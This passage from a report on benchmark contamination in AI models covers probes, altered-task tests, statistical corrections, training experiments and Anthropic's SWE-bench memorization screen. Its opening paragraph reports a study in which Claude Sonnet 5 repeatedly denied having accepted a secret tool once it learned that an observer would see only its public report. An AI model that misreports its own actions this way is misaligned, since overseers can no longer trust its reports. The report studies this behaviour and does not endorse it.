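Models' reports about themselves may also be unreliable. In another part of the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 had accepted a secret tool, and its acceptance was still in the conversation. When it learned that an observer would see only its public report, it denied every time that it had accepted the tool. A model can't look up its training data, so its denials about that data deserve even less trust.

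### Knowing and doing

A model may answer questions about a game correctly and still not use that knowledge when it plays. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of games, calls this the knowing-doing gap. In the dungeon game NetHack, models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, although they knew that this would end the game. *VideoGameBench* (2025) describes a similar failure by Llama 4 Maverick. The model wrote that it should leave a room by the door and had noted that the door was to its lower left, but it kept pressing "down" and stayed stuck against the wall.

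The gap also appears in very simple environments. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models move around grids described in text. They estimated what the models believed about their surroundings from both the models' reports and their internal activity. The models often had more reliable information about their surroundings than their moves suggested.

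*FlashAdventure* measured how much it helps to know the solution by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints from a walkthrough whenever it got stuck. In the Sherlock Holmes game, Claude reached every milestone in 758 turns with hints, but only one milestone in 1,000 turns without them. In an escape game set in an office, it didn't reach the first milestone even with hints, because it couldn't match the visual patterns in the puzzles. Exposure to a walkthrough might therefore have inflated Claude's score considerably in the first game and not at all in the second, a difference that asking it about the walkthrough would not have revealed.

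The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude is less informative. With the same harness, GPT-4o reached 4.6% of the milestones and Claude 6.6%, and neither finished a game. At that level of play, knowing small details about a tent or a newspaper could hardly have made a difference.

A model can also do better when playing than when questioned. GPT-4o encountered seven of the ten situations from the questions while playing and acted correctly in five of them, although none of its answers had been fully right. It may have worked out what to do from the screen, but a game may also trigger a memory that a question does not. GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` without being asked about it while working on the relevant code. A model that can't list the puzzles of Zork I might still type "echo" when it reads the description of the Loud Room.

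An auditor can ask the question from inside the game. The prompt contains a real transcript up to the moment before a decisive action, and the model has to give the next command. The model gets the same cues as in play but doesn't have to survive the first 200 moves. The transcript must not contain the hidden fact or any clue to it, or the model could get the answer from the prompt instead of from memory.

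### How to control a probe

A probe needs a comparison with tasks the model can't have seen, and invented tasks are the simplest choice. For a text adventure, the auditor makes up the title and opening of a game and asks for its solution, mixed in with questions about real games. If the model claims to know invented games as often as real ones, its claims aren't evidence of contamination.

Asking a model about invented tasks measures how readily it claims knowledge, but not how often it guesses correctly. To measure guessing, the auditor needs invented tasks with real answers. For software repair, the auditor can plant new bugs in the benchmark's projects, write fixes for them and label them with identifiers in the benchmark's format. Judges then grade all the model's answers without knowing which tasks are new.

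The formula from the quiz also works here. Suppose a model names the correct detail on 40% of the benchmark's tasks and on 25% of equally difficult new ones. The corrected recall rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%, half the raw figure. The formula assumes that the model always answers correctly when it remembers a task and otherwise guesses equally well on both sets.

Testing the probe on items the model is known to have seen shows whether the probe can detect exposure at all. Some companies let customers train a copy of a model on their own data. Following Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, an evaluator can train such a copy on some new items and check that the probe detects them. Without this step, a result of zero could mean either that the model has no memory of the benchmark or that the questions don't work. Refusals need to be counted separately, because a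 model may decline to answer a question about an item it has memorized.

If the questioner has seen the solution, as GPT-5 had, its questions may reveal it. The auditor can check for this by putting the same questions to an older model whose training ended before the fix existed. If that model also produces the patch, either the questions revealed it or it was easy to guess. The older model should be about as capable as the one under test, since a much weaker model might miss a hint that the newer one would pick up.

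## Evidence from controlled experiments

Records of a model's play and its answers to questions can show that it remembers a test, but not what it would have scored without that memory. Controlled experiments come closer to estimating that score. An auditor can test the same model on an altered version of the task, which also works for closed models. Researchers can also vary the training and compare the resulting models on the original task, though they have mostly done this with small open models.

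### Changing the task

There are several ways to alter an interactive task, and each removes a different part of an exposed model's advantage.

| Change | What an exposed model can still use |
|---|---|
| Rename objects and places | The whole solution, if it recognises the game |
| Move a hidden fact | Everything except that fact |
| Generate a new layout | The rules, the accepted commands and practice with similar layouts |
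| Write a new game | Practice with the genre |

Renaming the things in a game takes little work, but a model that recognises Zork I under new names can still follow the old route. Renaming can also make a game harder for everyone, because even a newcomer knows what a lamp is for but not what "Object 7" is for.

Changing a hidden fact is the clearest test, because a model that follows a remembered plan acts on the old fact first. For the safe in the earlier example, the auditor changes the combination from 4172 to 8305 and writes the new number on the slip in the attic. The task still takes a newcomer exactly as many moves. A model that relies on what it observes reads the slip and dials 8305, while one that follows the old walkthrough dials 4172 and fails to open the safe.

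That mistake is better evidence than the same action in the original game, where the auditor had to rule out an overlooked clue or a clever deduction. Nothing in the altered game points to 4172, so the model must have got the number from elsewhere, either from training or, if it can search the web, from a page about the original.

An auditor who moves an object should choose one whose original location few newcomers would try first, because a visit there is then stronger evidence of exposure. Suppose the auditor moves a key from a desk to a boathouse, and an exposed model would try the desk first 90% of the time. If half of all newcomers would also try the desk first, doing so gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If one newcomer in 50 would, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45.

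In software repair, the auditor can plant a different bug in the same function and write a new bug report for it. A model that responds with the original fix has memorized that fix. Moving the function to another file is less useful, because a model may open the old file only through familiarity with the project.

A model's behaviour on an altered task can provide evidence that it was exposed to the original, even without a drop in score that would suggest inflation. For example, a model might look in the desk, where the object was originally hidden, find nothing, then search the house as an unexposed model would and still earn full marks. Another model might keep dialling 4172, the original code, until it runs out of moves, and score lower than it would have if it had never seen the walkthrough. The drop in its score would then overstate the inflation.

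### Calculating the excess fall

Altered tasks can be harder or easier than the originals, so a fall in one model's score means little by itself. The auditor also needs to know how far the scores of unexposed models fall. Suppose a suspect model scores 80 on the original tasks and 50 on the altered ones, while comparison models average 60 and 52:

fall of the suspect model = 80 − 50 = 30

fall of the comparison models = 60 − 52 = 8

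excess fall = 30 − 8 = 22 points

The 8 points are an estimate of how much harder the altered tasks are. The other 22 need another explanation, and exposure is one.

Subtracting 8 assumes that the extra difficulty lowers every model's score by the same number of points, which may not be true. If it lowers every score by the same percentage, the suspect model's score should fall from 80 to about 69, and the excess is 19 points. If it lowers every model's odds of success by the same factor, the suspect model's score should fall to about 74, and the excess is 24 points.

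This problem almost disappears if the auditor instead predicts the suspect's score on the original tasks from its score on the altered ones. The suspect scored 50 on the altered tasks, close to the comparison models' 52, so all three assumptions predict about 58 on the originals. Its actual score was 80, which is 22 points higher. Good comparison models are therefore those that match the suspect on the altered tasks, where exposure helps least, rather than on the originals, where its score may be inflated.

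Chance can also produce a large excess fall. With 100 separate pass-or-fail tasks in each version and a single comparison model, the 95% interval for an excess fall of 22 points runs from about 3 to 41. With 50 tasks, the interval includes zero. Pairing each altered task with its original and adding more comparison models would narrow the interval.

*ConStat*, a statistical test from 2024, works in this second direction. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, compare a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a similar reference benchmark. They run a set of other models on both and fit a curve H that converts a reference score into the expected score on the original:

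δ = S(original) − H(S(reference))

H matches scores by rank. A model that would rank in the middle of the comparison models on the reference benchmark is expected to get a middling score on the original. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the original. Its actual score on the original is 72%, so δ is 35 points. The uncertainty estimate comes from repeating the calculation many times with random resamples of both the models and the questions.

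The method classifies a model as contaminated only if its advantage on the original benchmark fails to carry over to the reference. In this report's terms, it tests for inflation rather than exposure. It would therefore clear a model that had read every answer without benefiting, and could flag one that had practised heavily on the test's format without ever seeing the test.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what the method can detect. Rephrased questions reveal memory of exact wording, and new questions of the same kind reveal memory of particular items. A different benchmark for the same skill reveals gains confined to one benchmark, though ordinary differences between the two benchmarks can look like such gains. In tests on small models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated, their method detected 98% of the cases where the advantage from contamination did not extend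 to new questions, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

### Choosing comparison models

Comparison models need to be unexposed, or at least much less exposed than the suspect model. If they have also memorised the original tasks, their scores fall too, and the test underestimates the suspect's excess fall. As Dekoninck and colleagues note, this makes the test conservative. The problem is severe for Zork I because nearly every large language model has probably been trained on text about the game. People who have never played it would be a better comparison, although testing them is slow and expensive.

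The harness must be equally good for every model and for both versions of the tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the test. Before *ARC-AGI-3* came out, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model's weights were the same throughout, so training could not explain why the harness helped in one game and not the other.

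Even with good comparison models, altering a game can produce a false sign of contamination if the change affects some models more than others. Suppose the auditor moves a lamp from a living room to an oven. A model with good common sense searches the likely places first and wastes many moves, while a weaker model that searches at random is barely affected. The better model's score could fall 22 points more than the weaker model's even if it had never seen the game.

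An auditor can test whether the alteration itself lowers the score by writing unpublished games and altering them in the same way, moving objects from sensible places to odd ones. If the model's score falls as far on these games as on the published ones, the alteration is the cause. If it falls much further on the published games, earlier exposure to them is a better explanation.

Changing the format can have an even larger effect than moving an object. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovering rules, imitated five public games from *ARC-AGI-3* using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of the text versions. The preview version of that model had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark's semi-private games, but those games are different and harder, and the score also depends on the number of moves. The text versions could not reproduce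 the rules exactly because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. An auditor who rewrites a task this freely may make it much easier and so hide real contamination.

### An endless supply of test items

A program can generate so many items that no model could have memorised them all. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) proposes four requirements for such a test. It should measure real capabilities, change over time so that exposure gives no advantage, test the same skills at the same difficulty as it changes, and require few resources to renew.

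Their example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "ab" becomes "bc". They tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on ordinary English words and on nonsense words. These are the results with their plainest prompt, in percent of texts fully correct:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 82 | 40 | 34 |
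| Nonsense words | 16 | 20 | 18 |

The rule is equally simple for every shift, but a shift of 3 is more common online than 6 or 9. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's better results at that shift to contamination. A more cautious explanation is that GPT-4o had more practice with it, since the figures can't show that the model had seen any of the test texts. English words also make decoding easier, because a nearly correct word is easy to repair. That doesn't explain the encoding results, since the output is gibberish whether or not the input is English. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 64% of the English texts correctly but only 4% of the nonsense texts. It may have remembered how some common words look in that cipher.

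Newer models may no longer have this weakness, but the design is still useful. A text adventure generator could similarly use some layouts that are common in published games and others that are rare. If a model does well only on the common layouts, its average score overstates how much it has learned.

### Contamination tests on video games

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six well-known video games and looked for contamination in two of them. For one, Super Mario Bros., the researchers shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to restore the order. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 31% accuracy, compared with 9% for random guessing. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the game, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.71, where rank 1 is best; p = 0.11). The researchers conclude that visual memory did not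 matter much. Six models are too few to support this, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not have reached the usual threshold for significance. A model may also be able to order frames it has never seen, because Mario moves to the right.

The models were also asked to describe the level in words. Their descriptions were less similar to the real level than a description of the next level was. The description by o3 was about equally similar to both levels, which suggests that o3 had learned what Mario levels are generally like but not what this one is like.

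The evidence was stronger in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game in which the player exposes lies by presenting the right evidence. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases, then measured how closely these matched the real scripts. Models with closer matches scored higher in the game (r = 0.77). However, better models may both remember more of the scripts and play better, without their memory causing the higher scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the scripts slightly better than o1 did, but it scored 6 points while o1 scored 26.

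To reduce reliance on memory, the researchers replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A" and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. They also told models to forget the game, to explain each action by cause and evidence, and to judge whether they were relying on memory. Across six models, the correlation between script similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant. However, 0.62 is still a substantial correlation, and six models are too few to show that the decrease was real, so these results don't support the researchers' claim that the correlation disappeared.

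All these changes were made at once, so the separate effect of the new names is unknown. The plot also stayed the same, so a model that had memorised the original case could still match each item to the witness it contradicts. Changing the culprit or the decisive piece of evidence would have been a much better test. A model relying on the old script would then present the wrong item, and the auditor could count how often that happened.

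### Newly written games

Writing new games takes more work but leaves no old solutions to reuse. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio and told designers to avoid similarities with existing games. It also considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Each game is named with a four-character code so that players can't infer the goal from the name.

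The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for its competition. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to demonstrate how little a score on those games means.

A gap between scores on public and private games does not measure inflation either. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists July 2026 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The foundation made the public games easier on purpose, which could explain the whole difference.

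In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Scores are lower in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

High scores on these games can't come from published solutions, but they could come partly from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation describes how a developer could have a model repeatedly invent puzzles in a benchmark's style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. It believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or by design. It also accepts a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, since every test sends them to the company that runs the model.

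The competition avoids that last risk because entries run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it played, and nobody had trained its weights on the test games. Faisal reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

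Text adventures have no comparable collection of private games. If someone wrote one, its games would need to match the old ones in difficulty before a difference in a model's scores could be attributed to contamination. They could write more games than they need, have newcomers play both the old and the new ones, and keep a set of new games on which the newcomers do as well as on the old ones.

### Adding test material to a model's training

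Researchers can measure score inflation directly in an open model by training two copies that differ only in whether their training data includes the leaked material. Spiesberger and colleagues did this after searching Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates.

The search found duplicates for most CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For each problem, a program picked out the 100 most similar items in each of five training data sets, and AI judges then compared them with the problem. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. The researchers consider their figures lower bounds, partly because the search covered only 1% of the data from the main phase of training. However, checking hundreds of candidates per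 problem creates many chances for error. People checked a sample and found that the first judge had accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs to remove such mistakes.

The researchers then split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies or near-equivalents of one half, which they call "seen". They tested it on both that half and the other, "unseen" half. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ZebraLogic row is for paraphrases, one of several kinds of near-equivalent for that benchmark.

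| Benchmark and training material | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), no extra training | – | 66.0 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, near-equivalents | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic, no extra training | – | 36.9 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, near-equivalents | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 |
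| MBPP, near-equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points even on items for which the model had seen neither a copy nor a near-equivalent. Training on merely similar texts had almost no effect. Accuracy did not rise on another set of detective stories. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model got better at the benchmark but not at related tasks. The evidence for the lack of transfer is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout. Training on near-equivalents of MBPP items also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so there the model seems to have learned something more general.

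Near-equivalents produced almost no gain on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the test set.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of leaked material. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are near-equivalents of any given test item. They mixed near-equivalents of MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate and compared the result with training on clean data. After ten passes through the data, the gains in percentage points were:

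| Model | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Part of Olmo 3's gain on unseen items arose because the clean copy got worse during training. The rate is also less realistic than it sounds, because programming exercises such as flattening a list are extremely common and the search had found no near-equivalents of MuSR items. Since the researchers duplicated all 125 seen items at once, near-equivalents also made up 5% of the training examples.

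### Why renamed tasks can miss contamination

The MuSR results are a problem for anyone who tests a closed model with renamed or newly generated tasks. The copy of Olmo 3 trained on exact test items scored 87.9% on those items and 87.3% on the others. An auditor comparing the two scores might conclude from the 0.6-point difference that the model was uncontaminated, although the extra training had raised both scores by more than 21 points. On MBPP, the same comparison would have shown a difference of about 14 points.

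A large excess fall is therefore much more informative than a small one. Altered tasks can expose a model that has memorised particular answers, but a model that has learned how a benchmark's puzzles usually work keeps its advantage on the altered versions. To detect that kind of learning, the auditor needs a different benchmark that tests the same skill. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the result on such a benchmark beside each main result, and choosing a benchmark on which the model does clearly better than chance.

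Whether such a gain makes the score misleading depends on what the score is meant to measure, as with Angulo and colleagues' criterion. A model that has learned how Infocom's designers think will do well on an unseen Infocom game, but this ability, though real, may not help much with tasks in a warehouse.

### From small open models to large closed ones

These experiments show that leaked material can inflate scores, but we can't assume the increase would be the same size in a commercial model. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers added the material in a short, late stage of training. A commercial model might be trained on a walkthrough once among trillions of words, then go through months of further training that strengthens or weakens its memory of the text. A larger model may also retain more from a single exposure but depend less on that memory to complete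 the task.

The benchmarks also consisted of single questions. In a long game, a walkthrough is useful only if the model can follow it for hundreds of steps and recover when something goes wrong. Inflation could therefore be smaller than in these experiments or, for a very capable model, larger. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning in the test environment.

Researchers could run a closer equivalent by generating 100 text adventures, training an open model on walkthroughs for 50 of them and testing it on all 100. They could then move one hidden fact in each game and check how often they can tell, from the model's play in the altered versions, which games it had trained on. They could repeat the experiment on a closed model if the company lets customers train a copy of it, but this would still measure the effect of the customer's training rather than the company's earlier training.

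### Replaying a run and changing one fact

An altered game tests a whole run, and a model may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the altered fact. A more precise experiment starts just before the decisive moment:

1. Choose a recorded run and find a hidden fact that the model used.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to a step before the fact or any clue to it appeared.
3. Change the fact in the game's internal state, along with every later clue to it.
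4. Give the model the transcript so far and let it continue.
5. Repeat this many times, with and without the change.

In the safe example, the replay could stop at the front door. If the model then dials 4172 whether or not the combination has changed, it is not using the slip. If it climbs to the attic in both versions and dials the combination written on the slip, its success depends on what it observes, even if its training data included a walkthrough. All the continuations start from the same position, so differences in earlier luck can't explain the result. Twenty continuations still count as one piece of evidence about exposure, because they all test the same hidden fact.

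The runs without the change are necessary because the replay itself can affect a model. Some services keep a model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and an auditor may not be able to restore it from the visible transcript. The model then continues without its earlier plans and may do worse for that reason alone. Restarting the changed and unchanged versions from the same point gives both the same handicap.

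Most of what these experiments need already exists. TALES supports both the replay and the handover. The engine behind *ARC-AGI-3* can also re-execute recorded actions exactly, which its developers use to find bugs and check results. Ye and colleagues have tested models after moving objects in a text environment, and Zork's code is openly licensed, so anyone can make a version with the lamp in another room. Companies also use altered tests, as Anthropic did with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts.

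No published study seems to have combined these parts into the complete test and run it on a closed model. The hardest step is probably changing the fact without leaving a contradiction. If the transcript already mentions a bulge under the rug, for example, moving the trap door to the kitchen would contradict it. Someone has to check each change by hand, or have a scripted player finish the altered game from the same step using only what it can observe.

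## Evidence from developers who can search the training data

The company that trained a model can search the training data for the test, whereas reading trajectories, questioning the model and altering its tasks only allow inferences about what it saw. The company can also remove what it finds before training starts, and compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones. It could measure directly how much the leaked material inflated scores by training a second copy without it, though this would be very expensive for a large model.

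Anthropic used several of these advantages in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with the model. It had evidence of contamination for three kinds of benchmark. It reported SWE-bench scores after screening for memorized solutions, and CharXiv scores after testing the model on altered questions. It left out MMMU-Pro because it could not measure the effect of contamination.

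### What a search can settle

A developer who finds a gold patch or a walkthrough in the training data can establish contamination without a guess rate or a prior. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such searches miss most paraphrases, so an empty result is much weaker evidence that there was no contamination.

For an interactive task, the developer also has to decide what to search for. Searching for the opening lines of Zork I would find many articles that quote them but contain nothing that helps a player. It is better to search for a hidden fact together with the action that uses it, such as "Loud Room" close to "echo". With searches like this, OpenAI could find out which of the 54 Jericho games GPT-6 Astra was trained on solutions to, which can be inferred from its play for only a few of them. The searches would not show how many points the model gained from those solutions.

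### The SWE-bench screen

Mythos Preview scored far higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of software repairs. Scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3 | 77.8 | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 53.4 | 24.4 |

Anthropic filters test material out of its training data but still found signs of memorization on all three. On one problem, the model worked out, built and tested a fix. At the end it seemed to recall the gold patch, and its final code contained exactly the same helper functions.

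Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that the solution was memorized. The model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or comments with the same distinctive wording. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long stretches of identical comments.

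Anthropic applied both checks to every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older models. If any attempt was flagged, Anthropic removed that problem for all three models and recalculated the scores. It repeated the calculation across the whole range of cutoffs for the auditor's estimate because no single cutoff is obviously right. At the reference cutoff of 0.7, which Anthropic describes as deliberately strict, the screen removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every other cutoff, apart from some noise where fewer than about 30 problems remained.

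### Dupree's objection

K. Matthew Dupree objected that an imperfect detector could produce this result even if the whole lead came from memorization. *anthropic-error* (kmdupr33), the program behind the objection, simulates 500 problems. The older model solves about 400 of them, and the newer model solves the same 400 plus about 50 more, all of which the simulation treats as memorized. Each problem gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, and the program raises the scores of the 50 memorized problems by a random amount, to at most 0.9. The simulated detector therefore has some ability to recognise memorization but makes many mistakes.

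Without a filter, the newer model leads by about 10 points. At a cutoff of 0.7, it still leads by about 9.4, although none of the lead is genuine.

However, the program filters each model by that model's own scores, so the two models are scored on different sets of problems. This would hide memorization even if the detector were perfect. Removing exactly the 50 memorized problems from the newer model's set leaves it with 400 successes out of 450, or 88.9%. The older model keeps those 50 problems as failures and stays at 80%.

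Anthropic instead removed the same problems for every model. Under that rule, a perfect detector would cut the simulated lead to zero, and Dupree's imperfect one would cut it from 10 points to about 4.5. The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce the steady lead that Anthropic reported.

A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the remaining 4.5 points come entirely from memorization that the detector missed. A worse detector would miss more, and one whose scores had nothing to do with memorization would remove problems at random, leaving the lead about the same at every cutoff. Trying every cutoff avoids the risk of choosing a convenient one, but it doesn't show that the detector works.

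### What a partly effective screen would show

Suppose a new model solves everything an older one does, plus 60 more problems out of 500. It memorized 40 of those 60 solutions. A screen removes 50 problems, including 20 of the memorized ones. The other 30 removed problems are ones that both models solved or both failed.

| | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 450 |
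| Extra problems solved | 60 | 40 |
| Memorized | 40 | 20 |
| Genuine | 20 | 20 |
| Lead (points) | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Genuine part of the lead (points) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The screen removed 10% of the benchmark and narrowed the lead by 3.1 points, both consistent with Anthropic's figures. But memorization produced two thirds of the original lead and still accounts for half of the remaining lead.

The same totals could arise without memorization. The 20 extra solutions that the screen removed might have matched the gold patch only because there was one sensible way to fix the bug. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often the auditor misses memorized solutions and how often it flags original ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect but gives no error rates.

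A developer could estimate the auditor's error rates by writing new repair tasks, training a copy of the model on the gold patches for half of them, and checking which solutions the auditor flags.

Even without error rates for the auditor, the published figures make it unlikely that memorization explains the whole lead on SWE-bench Verified. The lead of 13.1 points is about 65 problems. After the screen, the lead was still at least 9.6 points, so the screen removed at most about 25 of those extra successes. If all 65 were memorized, the auditor missed more than 60% of them, at a cutoff that Anthropic chose to catch as many as possible. If half were memorized, the auditor may have caught most of them, which is more plausible.

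### Evidence from outside the screen

Anthropic's best argument is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. A memorized gold patch doesn't help on a private task, so these gains must come from something else. But we can't tell from them how much memorization added to the public scores, and Anthropic doesn't give the internal results alongside the screen. A method such as *ConStat* could use those results to predict what the model should have scored on SWE-bench.

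The argument therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement better than it supports the later, stronger statement that memorization "does not explain" it.

However, Anthropic reports in the caption to its chart that as it relaxed the filter and returned flagged problems to the test, the older models' success rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems were evidently harder for the older models, and Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them. The model may also just be better at hard problems.

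*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from about a month after Mythos Preview was announced, raises a problem that the screen could easily miss. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 tasks and must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones.

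According to the post, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. But OpenAI called these tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what a badly written test expects. It may also know later versions of the software, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. An auditor that compares whole patches might not count one remembered name in an otherwise original patch as memorization, even if the patch would fail without it.

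These tasks could account for most of the lead. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 tasks, so it may have failed all 82 faulty ones. If it did, more than 50 of Mythos Preview's 65 or so extra successes came from tasks that a solver without inside information should rarely pass. Comparing the two models on only the 82 faulty tasks would be more informative than another cutoff.

The post also questions the auditor's estimates. It reads median memorization probabilities of 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for Verified off Anthropic's chart, but OpenAI had found less contamination on Pro than on Verified. Either Mythos Preview's training data contained more of Pro than expected, or the auditor's estimates are unreliable.

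The way Anthropic combined the estimates may explain part of this. A problem counts as suspicious if any attempt by any of three models looks suspicious, so each problem has many chances to get a high score by accident. Solutions on Pro are also longer, which leaves more room for accidental similarities. The numbers can't be literal probabilities. If half of Pro's problems each had at least a 42% chance of being memorized, at least 21% of the benchmark would be memorized on average, which is more than the screen removed at its reference cutoff.

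The scores for Pro also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The chart implies that Mythos Preview scored 84.8% before filtering, but Anthropic's results table gives 77.8%. According to the caption, the two should match.

### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

Anthropic found direct evidence of exposure to CharXiv, a test that asks questions about charts from scientific papers. It had already removed training examples whose images matched those in the test, using perceptual hashes, which are short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. It then searched all the pretraining data for distinctive answers from the test and found most of the question-and-answer pairs as text, which the image filter had not caught.

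To measure the effect, Anthropic rewrote 100 items by hand so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a rewritten item might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. *Section 6*, an online summary of that part of the system card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered items.

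Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have raised the model's CharXiv score meaningfully, and reported the score. This evidence is stronger than the SWE-bench screen because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a memorised answer.

However, the test had only a hundred items. If the original and altered items were separate random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores would run from about 8 points lower on the altered items to 12 points higher. Inflation of 8 points would still explain only about a third of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 24.6 points without tools.

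The altered questions may also have been slightly easier, since all three models scored higher on them. If so, that would hide a small drop in scores from the lack of memorized answers. Where the charts were unchanged, a model trained on the original paper could still benefit from knowledge of what they showed.

MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions that combine text and images. Anthropic found many of the images in its training data, mostly through textbooks and homework-help sites. Few of the questions had an obvious variant of equal difficulty, and Anthropic judged that testing only the charts and figures would give a biased result. It therefore published no score.

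Openly withholding the MMMU-Pro score was cautious, and it told readers more than silently dropping the benchmark would have, because they learned that the model had been exposed to it. But it is hard to see why SWE-bench met the standard for publication if MMMU-Pro did not. Anthropic had no altered version of SWE-bench either, only a detector with unknown error rates and private results that readers can't inspect. It could have published the MMMU-Pro score with a similar warning.

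### An interactive task outside coding

Anthropic also estimated how much Mythos Preview had memorized of BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information online. Some answers had leaked onto the web and probably into the training data. Without search or any other tools, and with no reasoning before answering, the model got 24.0% right.

In the longer replies, the model worked towards the answer from what it knew. Among replies of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization. The bound isn't strict, because a model may remember an answer only when a search result prompts it. But some of the short correct answers may come from ordinary knowledge of the subject rather than from leaked test material.

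Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its tools. If it had memorized the answers to 15.1% of all the questions and got every one of those right, its success rate on the rest would be about 84.6%. Memorization would then have added between 2.3 points, if the model could have found the memorized answers at that same rate by searching, and 15.1 points, if it could have found none of them. A test without tools can't distinguish between these cases, but testers could narrow the range by running the model on new questions of similar difficulty.

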